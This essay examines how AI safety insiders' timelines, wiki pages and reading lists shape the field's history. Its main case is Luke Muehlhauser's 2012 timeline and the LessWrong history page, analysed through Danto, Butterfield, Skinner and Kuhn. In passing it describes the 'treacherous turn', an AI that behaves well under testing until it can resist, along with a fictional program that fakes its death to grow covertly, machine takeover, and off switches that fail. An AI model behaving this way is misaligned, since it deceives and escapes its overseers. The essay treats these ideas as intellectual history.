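# Timelines, wikis and course reading lists as histories of AI safety

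## What a timeline, a wiki and a reading list can say about history

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that aims to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, especially from systems more capable than people. Much of what a newcomer reads about its past comes from people who work in the field. Most of them set out to write a chronology for colleagues, a definition of a term, an answer to a common question or a plan for a course, rather than a history. Each still had to decide where the story begins, who is in it and what counts as an event.

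### The people who compile them

"Insider" here means anyone who works in AI safety, funds it or belongs to the community around it. Much of that community formed around an institute, a forum and a charitable movement. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000; it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, in 2013. His blog posts on how to reason well were the first material for LessWrong, a forum that opened in 2009 and became a main place for discussing the dangers of AI. Effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good, grew in the same years and drew on some of the same people. Its donors and organisations have funded and staffed much of AI safety, and its members have their own discussion site, the EA Forum.

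One person can work at an institute, appear in a timeline of it, edit the wiki entry on its ideas and teach the course that assigns its papers. But many researchers at universities and companies came to AI safety through machine learning and have no ties to these institutes, wikis or courses. A history written by an insider may leave them out simply because the writer does not know them.

### What a compiler has to decide

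A timeline is a dated list of past events. (People in AI safety also use "timelines" to mean forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive.) Luke Muehlhauser compiled one at the Singularity Institute in 2012, and contributors to Timelines Wiki, a site for such lists, have kept another since 2017. A wiki entry defines a topic. On LessWrong and the EA Forum it is also a tag that lists the posts users have filed under it, and any history in it tends to be a sentence on who coined the term. A question-and-answer page covers one thing that beginners ask, such as why anyone expects AI to be dangerous, and may mention a few names and dates. A course reading list sets out texts week by week. It may contain no dates, but a student who reads the texts in order can still come away with an idea of what came first.

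Compilers of all four face the same choices, whether or not they notice them. The starting point is the earliest event or text in the account. The inclusion rule is the test for including an event, person or text; a compiler may state it ("every organisation with paid staff") or just put down what comes to mind. Periodisation is the division of the past into named periods, including the choice of events that mark the breaks. The calendar fixes the order of a timeline, but a teacher may put a book of 2014 before an article of 1965 because the book is easier. Emphasis can come simply from the number of entries. A year with thirty entries looks eventful beside a year with two, even if the compiler merely had better records for it.

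### Six events and three beginnings

The starting point is the easiest of these choices to isolate, because a compiler can move it without changing any facts. For example, a compiler could take six events that would fit into almost any account of AI safety and begin the story in 1960, 2000 or 2016, keeping any earlier events as background.

| Event | Story begins in 1960 | Story begins in 2000 | Story begins in 2016 |
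|---|---|---|---|
| 1960: the mathematician Norbert Wiener warns in *Science* that a machine may pursue a purpose its makers did not really want | The founding statement | A forerunner | Distant background |
| 1965: the statistician I. J. Good describes an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines | The warning sharpens | A forerunner | Distant background |
| 2000: Yudkowsky and two others found the Singularity Institute | A revival | The beginning | Activity outside the field |
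| 2014: the philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | An old warning reaches the public | The founders win a hearing | A popular book from before the research |
| 2016: Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | Engineers return to Wiener's question | The mainstream comes round | The beginning |
| 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The warning falls due | The public catches up | The research finds its use |

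With the first beginning, the six events become the history of an early warning by scientists that their successors neglected. With the second, they become the history of a small group that was right before others were. With the third, they become the history of a branch of machine learning, with some colourful prehistory. Every column is factually correct, but they differ in their subject, which is an idea, a community or a research field. Each beginning suits one of those subjects and serves the others badly, so a compiler has reason to name the subject. Further evidence could narrow the choice. If letters or citations showed that the founders of 2000 took their concern from Good, that would support the link between 1965 and 2000, which otherwise rests only on the layout of a table.

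### From a list to a story

The three columns contain the same events but connect them differently. The American theorist of history Hayden White examined that difference in his 1980 essay *The Value of Narrativity in the Representation of Reality*, which compares three forms of historical writing. Annals only list events in order of date. A chronicle often seems to be developing into a story but typically does not become one. A historical narrative has a plot and an ending, and White argues that historians supply both because they want to give the events a moral meaning that the events do not have by themselves.

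Two rows of the table, "2014: Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*" and "2016: Amodei and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems*", are annals. "Once Bostrom had made the danger respectable, engineers at last took it up" is narrative. It adds a cause, a turning point and, in the words "at last", a judgement on everyone who waited. Any plot in a timeline is therefore likely to be in the introduction and the names of the periods, where the compiler connects events rather than just listing them.

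A single row can also contain a piece of plot. The American philosopher Arthur Danto made this point in a 1962 article and in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965), and *What did Danto show?* reconstructs the argument. Danto imagines an Ideal Chronicler, who knows every event as it happens and can write a complete record up to the present. In 1618 even this chronicler could not have written that the Thirty Years War was beginning, because nobody could know how long the war would last. The chronicler would have recorded Isaac Newton's birth like any other birth. Danto called a description of an event that refers to later events a "narrative sentence". An example is "In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what would become MIRI", which is true and useful but which nobody could have written in 2000.

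*What did Danto show?* distinguishes two reasons why contemporaries may be unable to describe an event as later writers do. Sometimes the outcome is still open, as in 1618, and sometimes the facts are all in place but the concept is missing. Charles Darwin searched a Welsh valley for fossils in 1831 and noticed none of the marks that a glacier had left on the rocks. Old photographs of the sky contain black holes that nobody could yet recognise. The philosopher Louis Mink thought that missing concepts limit historical knowledge as much as the unknown future does. Both limits apply to histories of AI safety. Calling the founding of 2000 "the start of the field" relies on what happened afterwards, and filing an article of 1965 under "AI alignment" relies on a term that came later.

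Philosophers disagree about how much follows from this. Danto found "an element of sheer arbitrariness" in the way historians organise events, and many have taken his argument to set history apart from the sciences. *What did Danto show?* answers that biologists are in the same position, since they can tell only many generations later whether a split in a population was the birth of a new species. It also considers the matter negligible in practice, because everyone already knows that an open question has to wait. That seems right for a researcher deciding what to investigate next, but less so for the reader of a list that editors revise over many years. Editors in 2017 could choose events for 2015 only by what seemed important in 2017, and editors in 2026 may choose others, so the two versions can disagree about 2015 even if every statement in both is true.

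### Writing the past towards the present

Hindsight does more damage when it governs the choice of people and events. The historian Herbert Butterfield made the classic complaint in *The Whig Interpretation of History* (1931). The Whigs were the English party that had stood for Parliament against the Crown, and Butterfield objected to histories of England told as a long contest between the friends and the enemies of progress. Historians who write this way relate each past event directly to the present. They sort people into those who helped progress and those who hindered it, and can then draw a line from Martin Luther through a succession of whigs to modern liberty. In time they forget that they drew the line and take it for a chain of causes. Yet Luther's movement happened to suit the ambitions of princes, and nobody knows what would have become of it otherwise.

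Butterfield notices that "How did religious liberty arise?" turns into a search for the people to whom we owe it, whereas someone immersed in the sixteenth century would more likely ask why people then were so given to persecution. In AI safety, "What did computer scientists in 1965 expect of intelligent machines?" similarly turns into "Who saw the danger first?" A timeline built to answer the second question has room for people who foresaw the danger and perhaps for a few who scoffed at it, but little room for the many who were working on something else for good reasons of their own.

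William Cronon, writing for the American Historical Association (2012), goes through the obvious weaknesses of "Whig history" as a term of abuse. Butterfield stretched the word to cover nearly any history in which something gets better, named hardly any of the historians he was attacking, and later wrote a book on the origins of modern science that traces the same kind of progress. Calling a timeline whiggish therefore doesn't refute it. But Butterfield's observation about length survives these criticisms, and it applies to a timeline with one line per event, which is about as abridged as history gets. History, he wrote, tends to become "more whig in proportion as it becomes more abridged", because a writer who must leave things out needs a quick test of importance, and importance to the present is the most readily available one.

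The same habit affects how people read single texts. Quentin Skinner's *Meaning and understanding in the history of ideas* (1969) gives the example of Marsilius of Padua, a fourteenth-century political writer who made some remarks, derived from Aristotle, on the executive role of a ruler and the legislative role of the people. Modern scholars debated whether Marsilius had founded the doctrine of the separation of powers. But he could not have meant to contribute to that doctrine, because it grew out of an argument about the fall of the Roman Republic that writers first made some two centuries after his death. Skinner's rule is that a description of what people in the past were doing can be correct only if they could have understood it as describing what they were doing.

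One form of the error is "reading back", or describing an old text with a concept that somebody coined later, which Skinner calls the "mythology of prolepsis". "Wiener set out the AI alignment problem in 1960" is an example. "Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine might pursue a purpose its makers did not really want" keeps the connection without the anachronism. The verbs "anticipated" and "failed to" are signs of reading back; Skinner objects to the second because "Failing presupposes trying". Historians can also read a person's later views into their earlier work. Textbooks call John Locke a liberal, but he defended a markedly authoritarian position in early writings, and a historian who projects his later views backwards misses the change of mind. Skinner also argues that a resemblance between two texts does not show that the later author had the earlier one in view. By that standard, the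 first column of the table, which has engineers "returning" to Wiener's question in 2016, needs evidence that they had Wiener in mind.

James Alexander argues in *The Triumvirate of the Cambridge School*, a close reading of Skinner's article and two companion pieces, that Skinner turned a sensible caution into an absolute ban, as though historical understanding were the only good kind. Alexander also repeats a critic's point that Skinner's own major history broke many of these rules. J. G. A. Pocock, a historian of the same school, had been more tolerant in 1962, allowing historians to write in abstract terms if independent evidence showed that thinkers of the time used them. Pocock's version suits a wiki better than Skinner's, because an editor can check whether an old text's author, or anyone around that author, used a term, and can say so in the entry if nobody did.

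Thomas Kuhn, the American historian and philosopher of science, criticized textbooks in a way that also applies to course reading lists. *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* argues that textbook writers must rewrite their books after every major change in a science, and that the rewriting hides the change. They mention only the parts of older work that look like contributions to today's problems. Students then suppose that scientists have always worked on these problems and have added one result to another, like bricks to a wall. Chemistry textbooks, for instance, credit Robert Boyle with the definition of an element, but he was paraphrasing a traditional definition in order to argue that elements do not exist.

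Relying on the recollections of insiders does not help either. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how the atomic theory of chemistry came about. In all of them, he appears to have been interested from early on in the problems that the theory would solve. According to Kuhn, those problems seem to have occurred to Dalton only together with their solutions, when the work was nearly done.

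A course on AI safety would follow this pattern if the teacher gave a week to a current problem, opened with a page from 1965 as the first statement of that problem, and then assigned recent attempts at a solution. But Kuhn was writing about mature sciences with an agreed body of theory, and people in AI safety often say that their field doesn't have one yet. So the comparison applies to the form of the teaching and the impression it may leave, but it gives no reason to think that AI safety has had a revolution that its reading lists conceal.

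### The case for simplifying

Much of the defence of these resources comes from their critics. Kuhn calls the textbook arrangement "unexceptionable" as a way of teaching, and grants that a beginner can learn even from the mistaken line about Boyle that chemistry has a past. Butterfield accepts that the general historian has to abridge, and adds that assumptions do no harm so long as the historian is aware of them. The essay *Danto's Dialectic* interprets Danto's argument as a reply to sceptics, in which the conditions they regard as barriers to knowledge of the past are what make it possible. A historian who could use no later knowledge would be left with the Ideal Chronicle, in which the war that began in 1618 could not be called the Thirty Years' War.

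Cronon defends abridgement on practical grounds. Without it there would be no history, only an unmanageable record, and readers who are not historians reasonably want to know how the present came about. A careful writer can abridge without casting people as heroes and villains, show where events took an unexpected turn, and judge people by standards we would think fair if later generations applied them to us. A timeline with one line per entry has little space for any of this, but it can at least include projects that failed.

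Teachers have a further excuse, since a student who faces several hundred papers needs a reading order, and ordering them by difficulty is not a claim about chronology. If Skinner is right that failing presupposes trying, a teacher who never tried to write a history has not failed at it. That is fair to the teacher, but it doesn't settle what students will conclude from the list, which depends on them as much as on anyone's intentions.

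Finally, a list with sources is often easier to check than a fluent story. A reader can follow the link beside an entry, find that the date is wrong and correct it, and a wiki keeps the earlier version on record. This catches false entries well but missing ones poorly, because an event that nobody listed has no link to follow. A stated inclusion rule makes some omissions easier to challenge. If a compiler promises to list every organisation with paid staff, a reader who knows of a missing one can report it as an error, rather than only argue that the list should have included it.

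## The Singularity Institute's chronology and wiki page, 2012 to 2013

On 31 March 2012, Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director of the Singularity Institute the year before, posted a timeline of AI risk on LessWrong. He began by saying that he would list "significant novel ideas and arguments" about AI as a possible catastrophe and stop at 1993. The timeline was part of a series about strategy. In the opening post, *AI Risk and Opportunity* (2012), he promised to take up questions such as whether anyone could persuade environmentalists to care about existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster. The history was preparation for those questions, and ten days before the timeline he had posted a narrative of the same subject to bring his readers "up to speed".

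Later that year, people working for the institute condensed this material into a LessWrong wiki page. The posts and the page both survive, and comparing them shows how much the history changed in the retelling.

### Earlier accounts of the Singularity

Earlier writers in this circle had mostly explained what "the Singularity" meant. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, had given this name to the point at which machines become more intelligent than people and the future stops being predictable. *What is the Singularity?*, John Smart's February 2001 introduction in The Kurzweil Library, gives a short history from Alan Turing, John von Neumann and I. J. Good to the discovery that computing was advancing at an accelerating rate. Eliezer Yudkowsky wanted to keep such trends separate from the word, and he explained how the meanings had become mixed in *Re: What is the singularity?*,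 a mailing list message from the same year. For example, world population fits a curve that reaches infinity in 2029 better than it fits ordinary exponential growth. People confused this with Vinge's Singularity because such a curve has a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Mitchell Howe wrote a page on the concept in 2002. His MIRI staff biography, *Mitchell Howe*, describes him as a supporter since the organisation's earliest days who taught high-school English before joining the staff in 2024. Joshua Fox (2010) compiled an informal bibliography. He credited Yudkowsky with many of the field's important works, "mostly in non-academic contexts", and referred readers to an older bibliography and a LessWrong wiki page for the rest. Good's 1965 article appears at the end, after Fox's signature, under the word "Also".

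Some of the claims these people passed on had no cited source. The institute's page "What is the Singularity?" credited Vinge with comparing the Singularity to black holes but cited nothing, and Wikipedia's editors then cited the institute. On LessWrong, *FAI FAQ draft*, a set of answers about "friendly AI", attributed the phrase "event horizon" to Vinge. A commenter found neither event horizons nor black holes in Vinge's 1993 essay and traced the claim back to the institute's page. Wikipedia's article *Technological singularity* still included the comparison in January 2013. Vinge had compared the Singularity to the centre of a black hole in a 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, so the claim was roughly right, but nobody who repeated it had pointed readers to a source that confirmed it.

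Wikipedia's editors began their history of the idea with Friedrich Engels, who had written about the growth of knowledge. Muehlhauser chose to write about danger rather than acceleration, so he started instead in New Zealand in 1863.

### A narrative that ends at the institute

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then living in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper about machines that would one day replace people as the dominant creatures on Earth. Muehlhauser's narrative goes from Butler through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, two John W. Campbell stories and Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics to Turing and Good. A "modern era" begins with Vinge and the extropians mailing list, which people interested in radical technology had started in 1991. He follows this with biographical sections on Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Muehlhauser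 apologised in the text for treating Yudkowsky in more detail than the other two, explaining that he and Yudkowsky worked together.

The apology makes readers aware of the bias but doesn't reduce it. The post is about humanity's growing awareness of AI risk, yet it includes Yudkowsky's percentile in a childhood talent search and the page of a Vinge book that decided his career. Part of it also reports on the institute's own development. It covers a gathering in May 2000 where Yudkowsky discussed the idea of an organisation with Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, a $100,000 donation from the investor Peter Thiel in 2006, and the reforms of 2011, when Muehlhauser took charge and the institute got its first donor database.

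Muehlhauser also used a proposal by Good to connect the early and modern parts. In 1970, Good had proposed that somebody should found an association to discuss the implications of superintelligent machines. Muehlhauser added that "unfortunately" nobody did so until the Extropy Institute in 1991 or the Singularity Institute in 2000. This presents his employer as the answer to Good's proposal, but Muehlhauser offered no evidence that the founders had it in mind.

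He called Yudkowsky's long 2001 paper, *Creating Friendly AI*, both brilliant and frustrating, and listed more than thirty earlier works that it could have cited. He also quoted Yudkowsky's 2006 statement that, as far as Yudkowsky could tell, there were no major works to cite. Few directors would publish such criticism of their own institute's founder. The list is among the most useful parts of the post because readers can look up every item.

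Several readers disliked the treatment of living colleagues. One laughed on reaching a major heading that was just Yudkowsky's name, and suggested a heading about his contributions instead, since outsiders already accused the forum of worshipping him. Another thought the post read like a "high school history textbook", with Muehlhauser assessing Yudkowsky's papers as a teacher might assess George Washington's battle plans. These complaints were about tone, but a better argument supports them. A person's importance in a history depends partly on what happens afterwards, as Arthur Danto pointed out, and in 2012 most of what would make Yudkowsky or Bostrom important or unimportant had not happened yet. Muehlhauser was therefore betting when he chose these three. The bet turned out fairly well for Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* reached a large public two years later.

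He did revise the text when readers objected to particular words. He changed "exceptionally bright kid" to "bright kid", and where he had credited a mailing list linked to the institute with some of the world's "most advanced" work in decision theory, he changed the phrase to "most interesting". But he still describes Vinge only as a "novelist", although one reader asked him to add that Vinge was a professor of computer science. The reader said that people often dismissed AI risk as something "straight out of science fiction" and that the title would help. The addition would have been accurate, but the reader wanted it to make the post more persuasive.

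### Thirteen entries, from 1863 to 1993

Each entry in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity: A Timeline of Early Ideas and Arguments* (2012) has a date, one or more ideas in bold type, and usually a quotation.

| Date | Text | Ideas that the entry credits to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1863 | Butler, *Darwin among the Machines* | Machines as an existential risk; giving up machine technology |
| 1921 | Čapek, *R.U.R.* (play) | Robots as an existential risk |
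| 1947 | Jack Williamson, *With Folded Hands* (story) | Fragility and complexity of human values; "perverse instantiation" |
| 1948–49 | Von Neumann, lectures | A precursor of the intelligence explosion |
| 1951 | Turing, lecture | A possibly rapid move from machine intelligence to machine takeover |
| 1959 | Good, lecture | Intelligence explosion; the need for human-friendly goals |
| 1966 | D. F. Jones, *Colossus* (novel); a book by Cade | Arms race for superintelligence; a "singleton" |
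| 1970 | Good, article | An association to study the matter; why switching off the power may fail; "pointless" optimisation |
| 1974 | Julius Lukasiewicz, article | Nobody can predict much about what follows superintelligence |
| 1977 | Thomas J. Ryan, *The Adolescence of P-1* (novel) | Stealthy takeover of a network; convergent instrumental goals; the "treacherous turn" |
| 1982 | Good, chapter | Building the superintelligence first and asking it to solve ethics |
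| 1988 | Hans Moravec, *Mind Children* | Rushing towards AI as a protection against other dangers |
| 1993 | Vinge, essay | Physical confinement will not hold a superintelligence |

Much of the right-hand column uses the vocabulary of 2012. Bostrom made "existential risk" a technical term in a 2002 paper, so neither Butler nor Čapek could have used it in that sense. "Singleton" is Bostrom's word for a world with a single supreme decision-maker. "Perverse instantiation" and "treacherous turn" come from *Superintelligence*, which Bostrom had not yet finished. Muehlhauser cited it as "forthcoming", and in May 2013 he added a placeholder comment to the timeline so he would have something to link to. Until the book came out in 2014, readers could not check whether the 1947 story fitted Bostrom's definition.

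This is reading back, which Quentin Skinner objected to, but it does more harm in some entries than in others. The robots in Williamson's story follow their directive "to serve and obey and guard men from harm" so thoroughly that they interfere in every part of life and lobotomise people who resist. Bostrom uses "perverse instantiation" to mean that an AI satisfies the wording of its goal in a way its makers would hate. Williamson could have accepted that as a fair account of his plot. Muehlhauser also marks the phrase as "the language of" Bostrom, so readers can tell that it came later.

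The 1977 entry is weaker. In Ryan's novel, a program spreads through computer networks, learns to improve itself and fakes its own death so that it can grow in secret. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is the argument that an AI's good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of what it will do later, because a weak AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well until it is strong enough to resist. Ryan's program hides from people who want to destroy it, but a reader need not conclude anything about testing from that. The rule was to list ideas and arguments, but this entry credits an incident in a thriller with an argument that someone else made decades later.

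Four of the thirteen entries rest wholly or partly on fiction, and a novelist who invents a disaster hasn't necessarily claimed that it could happen. Even Butler's letter, which he signed "Cellarius", is hard to classify, because readers have long disagreed about how far he was joking when he called for war to the death against every machine.

The labels came from *Superintelligence*, and an online reading group for the book linked to the timeline in November and December 2014. The links appeared in its posts on the treacherous turn and on "malignant failure modes", Bostrom's heading for problems such as perverse instantiation. Members could thus find a prehistory of Bostrom's concepts that Muehlhauser had selected and named with those concepts already in mind.

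### What the rule shuts out

Muehlhauser said he had excluded texts that discuss only whether AI is possible, such as Turing's 1950 paper, and attempts to predict when it will arrive. A third exclusion emerged when a reader proposed *The Terminator*, arguing that most people think of the 1984 film when they hear about dangerous AI. Muehlhauser asked which new idea it had contributed. The reader conceded that it had contributed none, but compared it to a recent paper by the philosopher David Chalmers, which had also brought old ideas to more people. Muehlhauser replied that this was why he had left the film out.

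He was applying his rule consistently, and the exchange shows how much the rule leaves out. A list of first appearances doesn't record how far a worry spreads, who hears of it or who laughs at it. It also omits organisations, conferences and money, although it includes Good's proposal for an association because a proposal is an idea.

The novelty rule also fits badly with a claim at the top of the timeline, where Muehlhauser wrote that the ideas did not come from "a Few Great Men" but developed gradually as they "passed from mind to mind". To support this claim about influence, a compiler would have to record repetitions and borrowings, which the rule excludes. The "also see" notes under some entries add back a few later texts but don't show who had read whom.

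The entry for Turing's 1951 lecture quotes his expectation that machines will "take control", then cuts off the rest of the sentence with an ellipsis. The missing part refers to *Erewhon*, the novel in which Butler used his ideas about machines. Including it would have documented a link between Butler in 1863 and Turing in 1951, which would have been the best support for "mind to mind" in the list.

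Two omissions are harder to explain by the rule. In the narrative, Muehlhauser had quoted Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), in which a thinking machine designs a better machine and improves itself faster and faster. He called it perhaps the earliest description of recursive self-improvement. Ten days later, the timeline left the story out, listing a precursor of the intelligence explosion under 1948 and the idea itself under 1959. By his own rule and evidence, the story should have had an entry under 1935.

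Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning about machines that pursue the wrong purpose is missing too. The note under Williamson's 1947 story, which arguably already covered that idea, refers readers to Asimov, Marvin Minsky and others who came later, and it could have included Wiener. His name comes up only in the comments, where Muehlhauser quoted a philosopher's 1974 article about Wiener's "slave paradox", the difficulty of wanting a machine to be both independent and subservient.

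Muehlhauser explained the end date by saying that interest grew after 1993 and new ideas came too quickly. He added that much of the early discussion on the extropians list was unavailable because subscribers had agreed to keep posts from before 1998 private. Wei Dai, a computer scientist and a regular on the forum, found posts from 1996 and 1997 in the archive that Muehlhauser had uploaded. Muehlhauser answered that he had probably got the year wrong, but he never changed the sentence in the timeline, so the correction appears only in the comments.

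### Cherry-picking and hero worship

The grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where Muehlhauser went to work after leaving the institute, keeps a copy of the timeline printed on 31 May 2016. The copy is useful because it shows each commenter's name and the score readers gave each comment. Muehlhauser appears in *AI Risk & Opportunity* under his user name, lukeprog (2012).

A commenter called Dmytry accused Muehlhauser of "creating a cherry picked set". He thought most people with relevant knowledge were sceptical of "foom", slang for an AI that improves itself very fast, and of the "scary idea", the institute's view that such an AI would probably be disastrous. Muehlhauser asked who had criticised either before 1993. Dmytry replied by asking who had criticised God before theists promoted the notion. His point was that people who don't hold a strange belief seldom write against it until it becomes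 popular, and until then just express other opinions. Muehlhauser repeated that his timeline ended in 1993 and asked to hear of any earlier criticism. Another reader urged Dmytry to take the question literally, since Muehlhauser could include critics only if they had left something to cite.

At least one leading practitioner had discussed AI as a danger more than thirty years before the cut-off. In 1960 Arthur Samuel, an IBM engineer known for a program that learned to play checkers, answered Wiener in *Science* with an article subtitled "A Refutation". He argued that a machine has no will of its own and only works out the consequences of what people have put into it. Because Muehlhauser left out Wiener, he also missed Samuel, Wiener's best-known opponent.

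Muehlhauser's own work also supports Dmytry's more general point. In the narrative, he remarks that the AI scientists of the 1950s to 1970s showed little interest in safety, and that Ray Kurzweil's 1990 book on intelligent machines did not mention the risk. These are the "other opinions" Dmytry meant, and neither could qualify for the timeline, which lists early arguments for a danger. Such a list doesn't have to survey expert opinion, and Muehlhauser never said it did, so the charge of cherry-picking doesn't hold given his stated purpose. The charge does apply to anyone who takes thirteen entries spread over 130 years as evidence that informed people were generally worried.

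Wei Dai raised a more basic objection. He thought the post was probably not worth the time, because knowing who first had an idea does little to settle what people should do now. Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, replied that his assistants had done most of the work and that there had been a remote chance of finding a good idea that was new to him, though he admitted he hadn't found one. His main reason was that an accurate history shows how many people were involved, which can reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people estimate how often thinkers reach the same conclusions independently. Wei Dai's comment scored 7 points and Muehlhauser's reply scored 9.

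The argument about hero worship holds up fairly well. A newcomer who met all these ideas in Yudkowsky's blog posts could learn from the timeline that Good had seen the trouble with the off switch by 1970. Even the anachronistic labels help, since they credit earlier writers rather than present ones, whereas Whig history usually flatters the present. There is little evidence of an actual effect. One reader of the narrative reported, with a smiley, that it had cut their worship of Yudkowsky "by between 20% to 40%", and others thought the same post encouraged hero worship. A list of firsts also has its own heroes, and Good gets three of the thirteen entries in this one.

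The timeline is much less useful for counting independent discoveries, which requires establishing that the people listed did not influence one another. Good had worked with Turing during the war, and Turing had read Butler, so three of the best-known names on the list may count as only one independent discovery. Without information about who influenced whom, the thirteen entries could represent many separate discoveries or very few.

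### The bibliography

That spring Muehlhauser compiled a third list, *AI risk bibliography (draft)* (2012), using a different rule from the first two. He included only works with an extended analysis of AI risk, apart from a few of the oldest, and asked readers what he had missed. The draft has 82 entries and the finished bibliography has 89.

Although one person made both lists within weeks of each other, they differ considerably on the period up to 1993. The draft has ten works from those years, only six of which are main texts of timeline entries. It omits the timeline's novels and play, as well as von Neumann and Turing, who had given the subject a few sentences each. Wiener is missing from both lists. The draft instead includes works such as Good's 1965 article, the philosopher Laszlo Versenyi's *Can Robots Be Moral?* and Minsky's afterword to a Vinge story.

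The draft can be used to check the narrative for the years after 1993. Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel each have seven entries, counting joint works. Yudkowsky and J. Storrs Hall, an engineer whom Muehlhauser mentioned in the narrative only in a string of citations, each have five. Entry counts are a crude measure, since a short blog post counts as much as a book, but they suggest that the narrative's three central figures were given that place partly because Muehlhauser knew them.

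The bibliography partly answers Dmytry's complaint. Its rule covers discussion of whether the risk is real as well as proposed solutions, so it includes Frank Tipler's paper on the "inevitable goodness" of the Singularity and a conference paper on why "Friendly AI" would not work. By contrast, AI Impacts' *List of sources arguing for existential risk from AI* (2022) is limited by its title to one side. Muehlhauser's bibliography does, however, exclude most of "machine ethics", a literature in which philosophers and computer scientists ask how to make ordinary machines behave morally. It includes only those works that deal explicitly with existential risk. This exclusion is reasonable for a specialised bibliography, but it leaves out a neighbouring group of academics who had been publishing on the morals of machines for two decades.

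### A plan for an encyclopedia

In May 2012 Muehlhauser's *A Scholarly AI Risk Wiki* (2012) proposed something far larger, an online encyclopedia modeled on Scholarpedia, whose articles come from chosen experts. Anyone could read it, but only authors selected by the institute could write for it, at about the level of *Scientific American*. The institute's researchers would be the first editors. There would be no formal peer review, but authors would keep revising their articles as experts commented. Muehlhauser listed more than a hundred possible articles, beginning with ones on Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Goertzel and the researcher Carl Shulman, and including one called "History of AI Risk Thought".

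His main argument was that nobody outside a small circle could find out what the circle thought. He said that most research on AI risk had never been written up and was in the heads and private documents of people like Yudkowsky and Bostrom. To get a clear picture, a newcomer would need several books, hundreds of articles and posts, the archives of a mailing list and dozens of hours of conversation with the experts. A single journal article could not answer every reader's objections, but a wiki would let each reader go straight to the point in dispute. If most of the work was unpublished, only insiders could write the field's history, and outsiders could not check their account.

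Muehlhauser estimated $48,000 for 1,920 hours of staff time, $384,000 for part-time researchers and writers over two years, and $30,000 for design and hosting, which comes to $462,000. A reader noticed that the staff hours made sense only at 80 a month, although Muehlhauser had written 80 a week. Another reader thought the amount for design was too high, since good wiki software was free.

The more serious objections were to the project itself. One commenter wrote that the internet was full of abandoned wikis and asked what would make anybody spend an hour revising a page after the first enthusiasm had passed. Muehlhauser answered that he would pay people and had "no hope" of doing it with volunteers alone. A researcher who ran a private wiki at Bostrom's institute in Oxford said it had not been a great success and suggested that a dozen well-kept pages would be enough. Somebody else raised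 the alternative of a book and compared its advantages, such as a fixed reading order, with those of a wiki.

Wei Dai suggested three better uses for the money: writing up the unpublished ideas as posts or papers, improving LessWrong's existing wiki, and helping AI risk become an academic discipline. He had also noticed that Muehlhauser tended to explain the basics carefully but lose energy before reaching the "good stuff", and gave the series on strategy as one example.

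Another discussion was about who would control the content. Using LessWrong's wiki would cost little, and volunteers might help. But the institute would want the final say over a statement of its own case, which it could hardly claim on a wiki that belonged to the whole forum. One commenter imagined an edit war over the page on Yudkowsky, in which somebody added criticism that the institute considered silly. The institute could refuse such edits on its own site. That might have made the encyclopedia more consistent, but the institute would also have been judging criticism of its own founder.

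### "History of AI Risk Thought"

The institute began with the cheaper option of improving the existing wiki. On 7 November 2012 the project's manager reported in *AI risk-related improvements to the LW wiki* (2012) that the institute had "massively improved" it in preparation for the more ambitious one, and credited Wei Dai with the suggestion. The manager thanked eleven people, including Joshua Fox, the bibliographer of 2010. The project had put content before presentation, so some grammar and style still needed work, and the manager hoped the forum's users would help.

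The history page opens with a note crediting Muehlhauser's series and then has six paragraphs. Some of the page's statements differ a good deal from his.

| Subject | Muehlhauser's two posts | "History of AI Risk Thought" |
|---|---|---|
| Asimov's laws of robotics | People popularly identify concern for AI safety with them | The "first concerns with AI safety" |
| Turing | 1950: machines may match human intelligence; 1951: expect them to take control | 1950 only: expect machines that converse like people |
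| Von Neumann and Good | Von Neumann had a "precursor idea" | Good "based his work" on von Neumann |
| Good's warnings | 1959: the outcome may be Utopia or extermination | The first "explicit statement" comes in 1970 |
| Vinge | Novel in 1992, essay in 1993 | Popularises the concept in 1992, novel in 1993 |
| Machine ethics | A "communication gap" separates it from work on AI risk | Part of the same development |
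| Hanson and Bostrom | A section each | Absent |
| Singularity Institute | Follows a conversation at a gathering in May 2000 | The "natural result" of Yudkowsky's research |

The mistake about Vinge is the easiest to prove. Vinge wrote in a note at the head of *Technological Singularity* (1993) that he had presented the essay at a symposium on 30 and 31 March 1993. His novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* came out in 1992, as Muehlhauser had written. The wiki's writers swapped the two years and dropped a word from the novel's title. The one-year error matters mainly because they dated the subject's "modern era" from Vinge's popularisation of the concept, which puts the break between their two periods in the wrong year too.

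The omission of Turing's warning is more serious. Muehlhauser deliberately excluded Turing's 1950 paper from the timeline because it concerned only the possibility of thinking machines, and included his 1951 lecture because it concerned machines taking control. The wiki page includes the paper and omits the lecture. Readers learn that Turing, a founder of computer science, predicted machines that could converse well, but not that he also predicted they would take control. Good's 1959 lecture is missing too. Without the two lectures, the page could date the first explicit statement of the risk to 1970, even though it opens with Butler's warning of 1863.

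The page's sentence about von Neumann presents a resemblance as an influence. Muehlhauser had observed that von Neumann "came very close" to the idea of an intelligence explosion, but cited nothing to show that Good had built on von Neumann's work. Good may have done so, but a reader of the page would take it as established. The writers also read a later idea into Minsky's 1984 worry that people cannot state their wishes clearly enough for a machine. They compared it with "CEV" (coherent extrapolated volition), Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for giving an AI the wishes that people would have if they knew more and had thought longer. Muehlhauser had quoted the same passage without that comparison.

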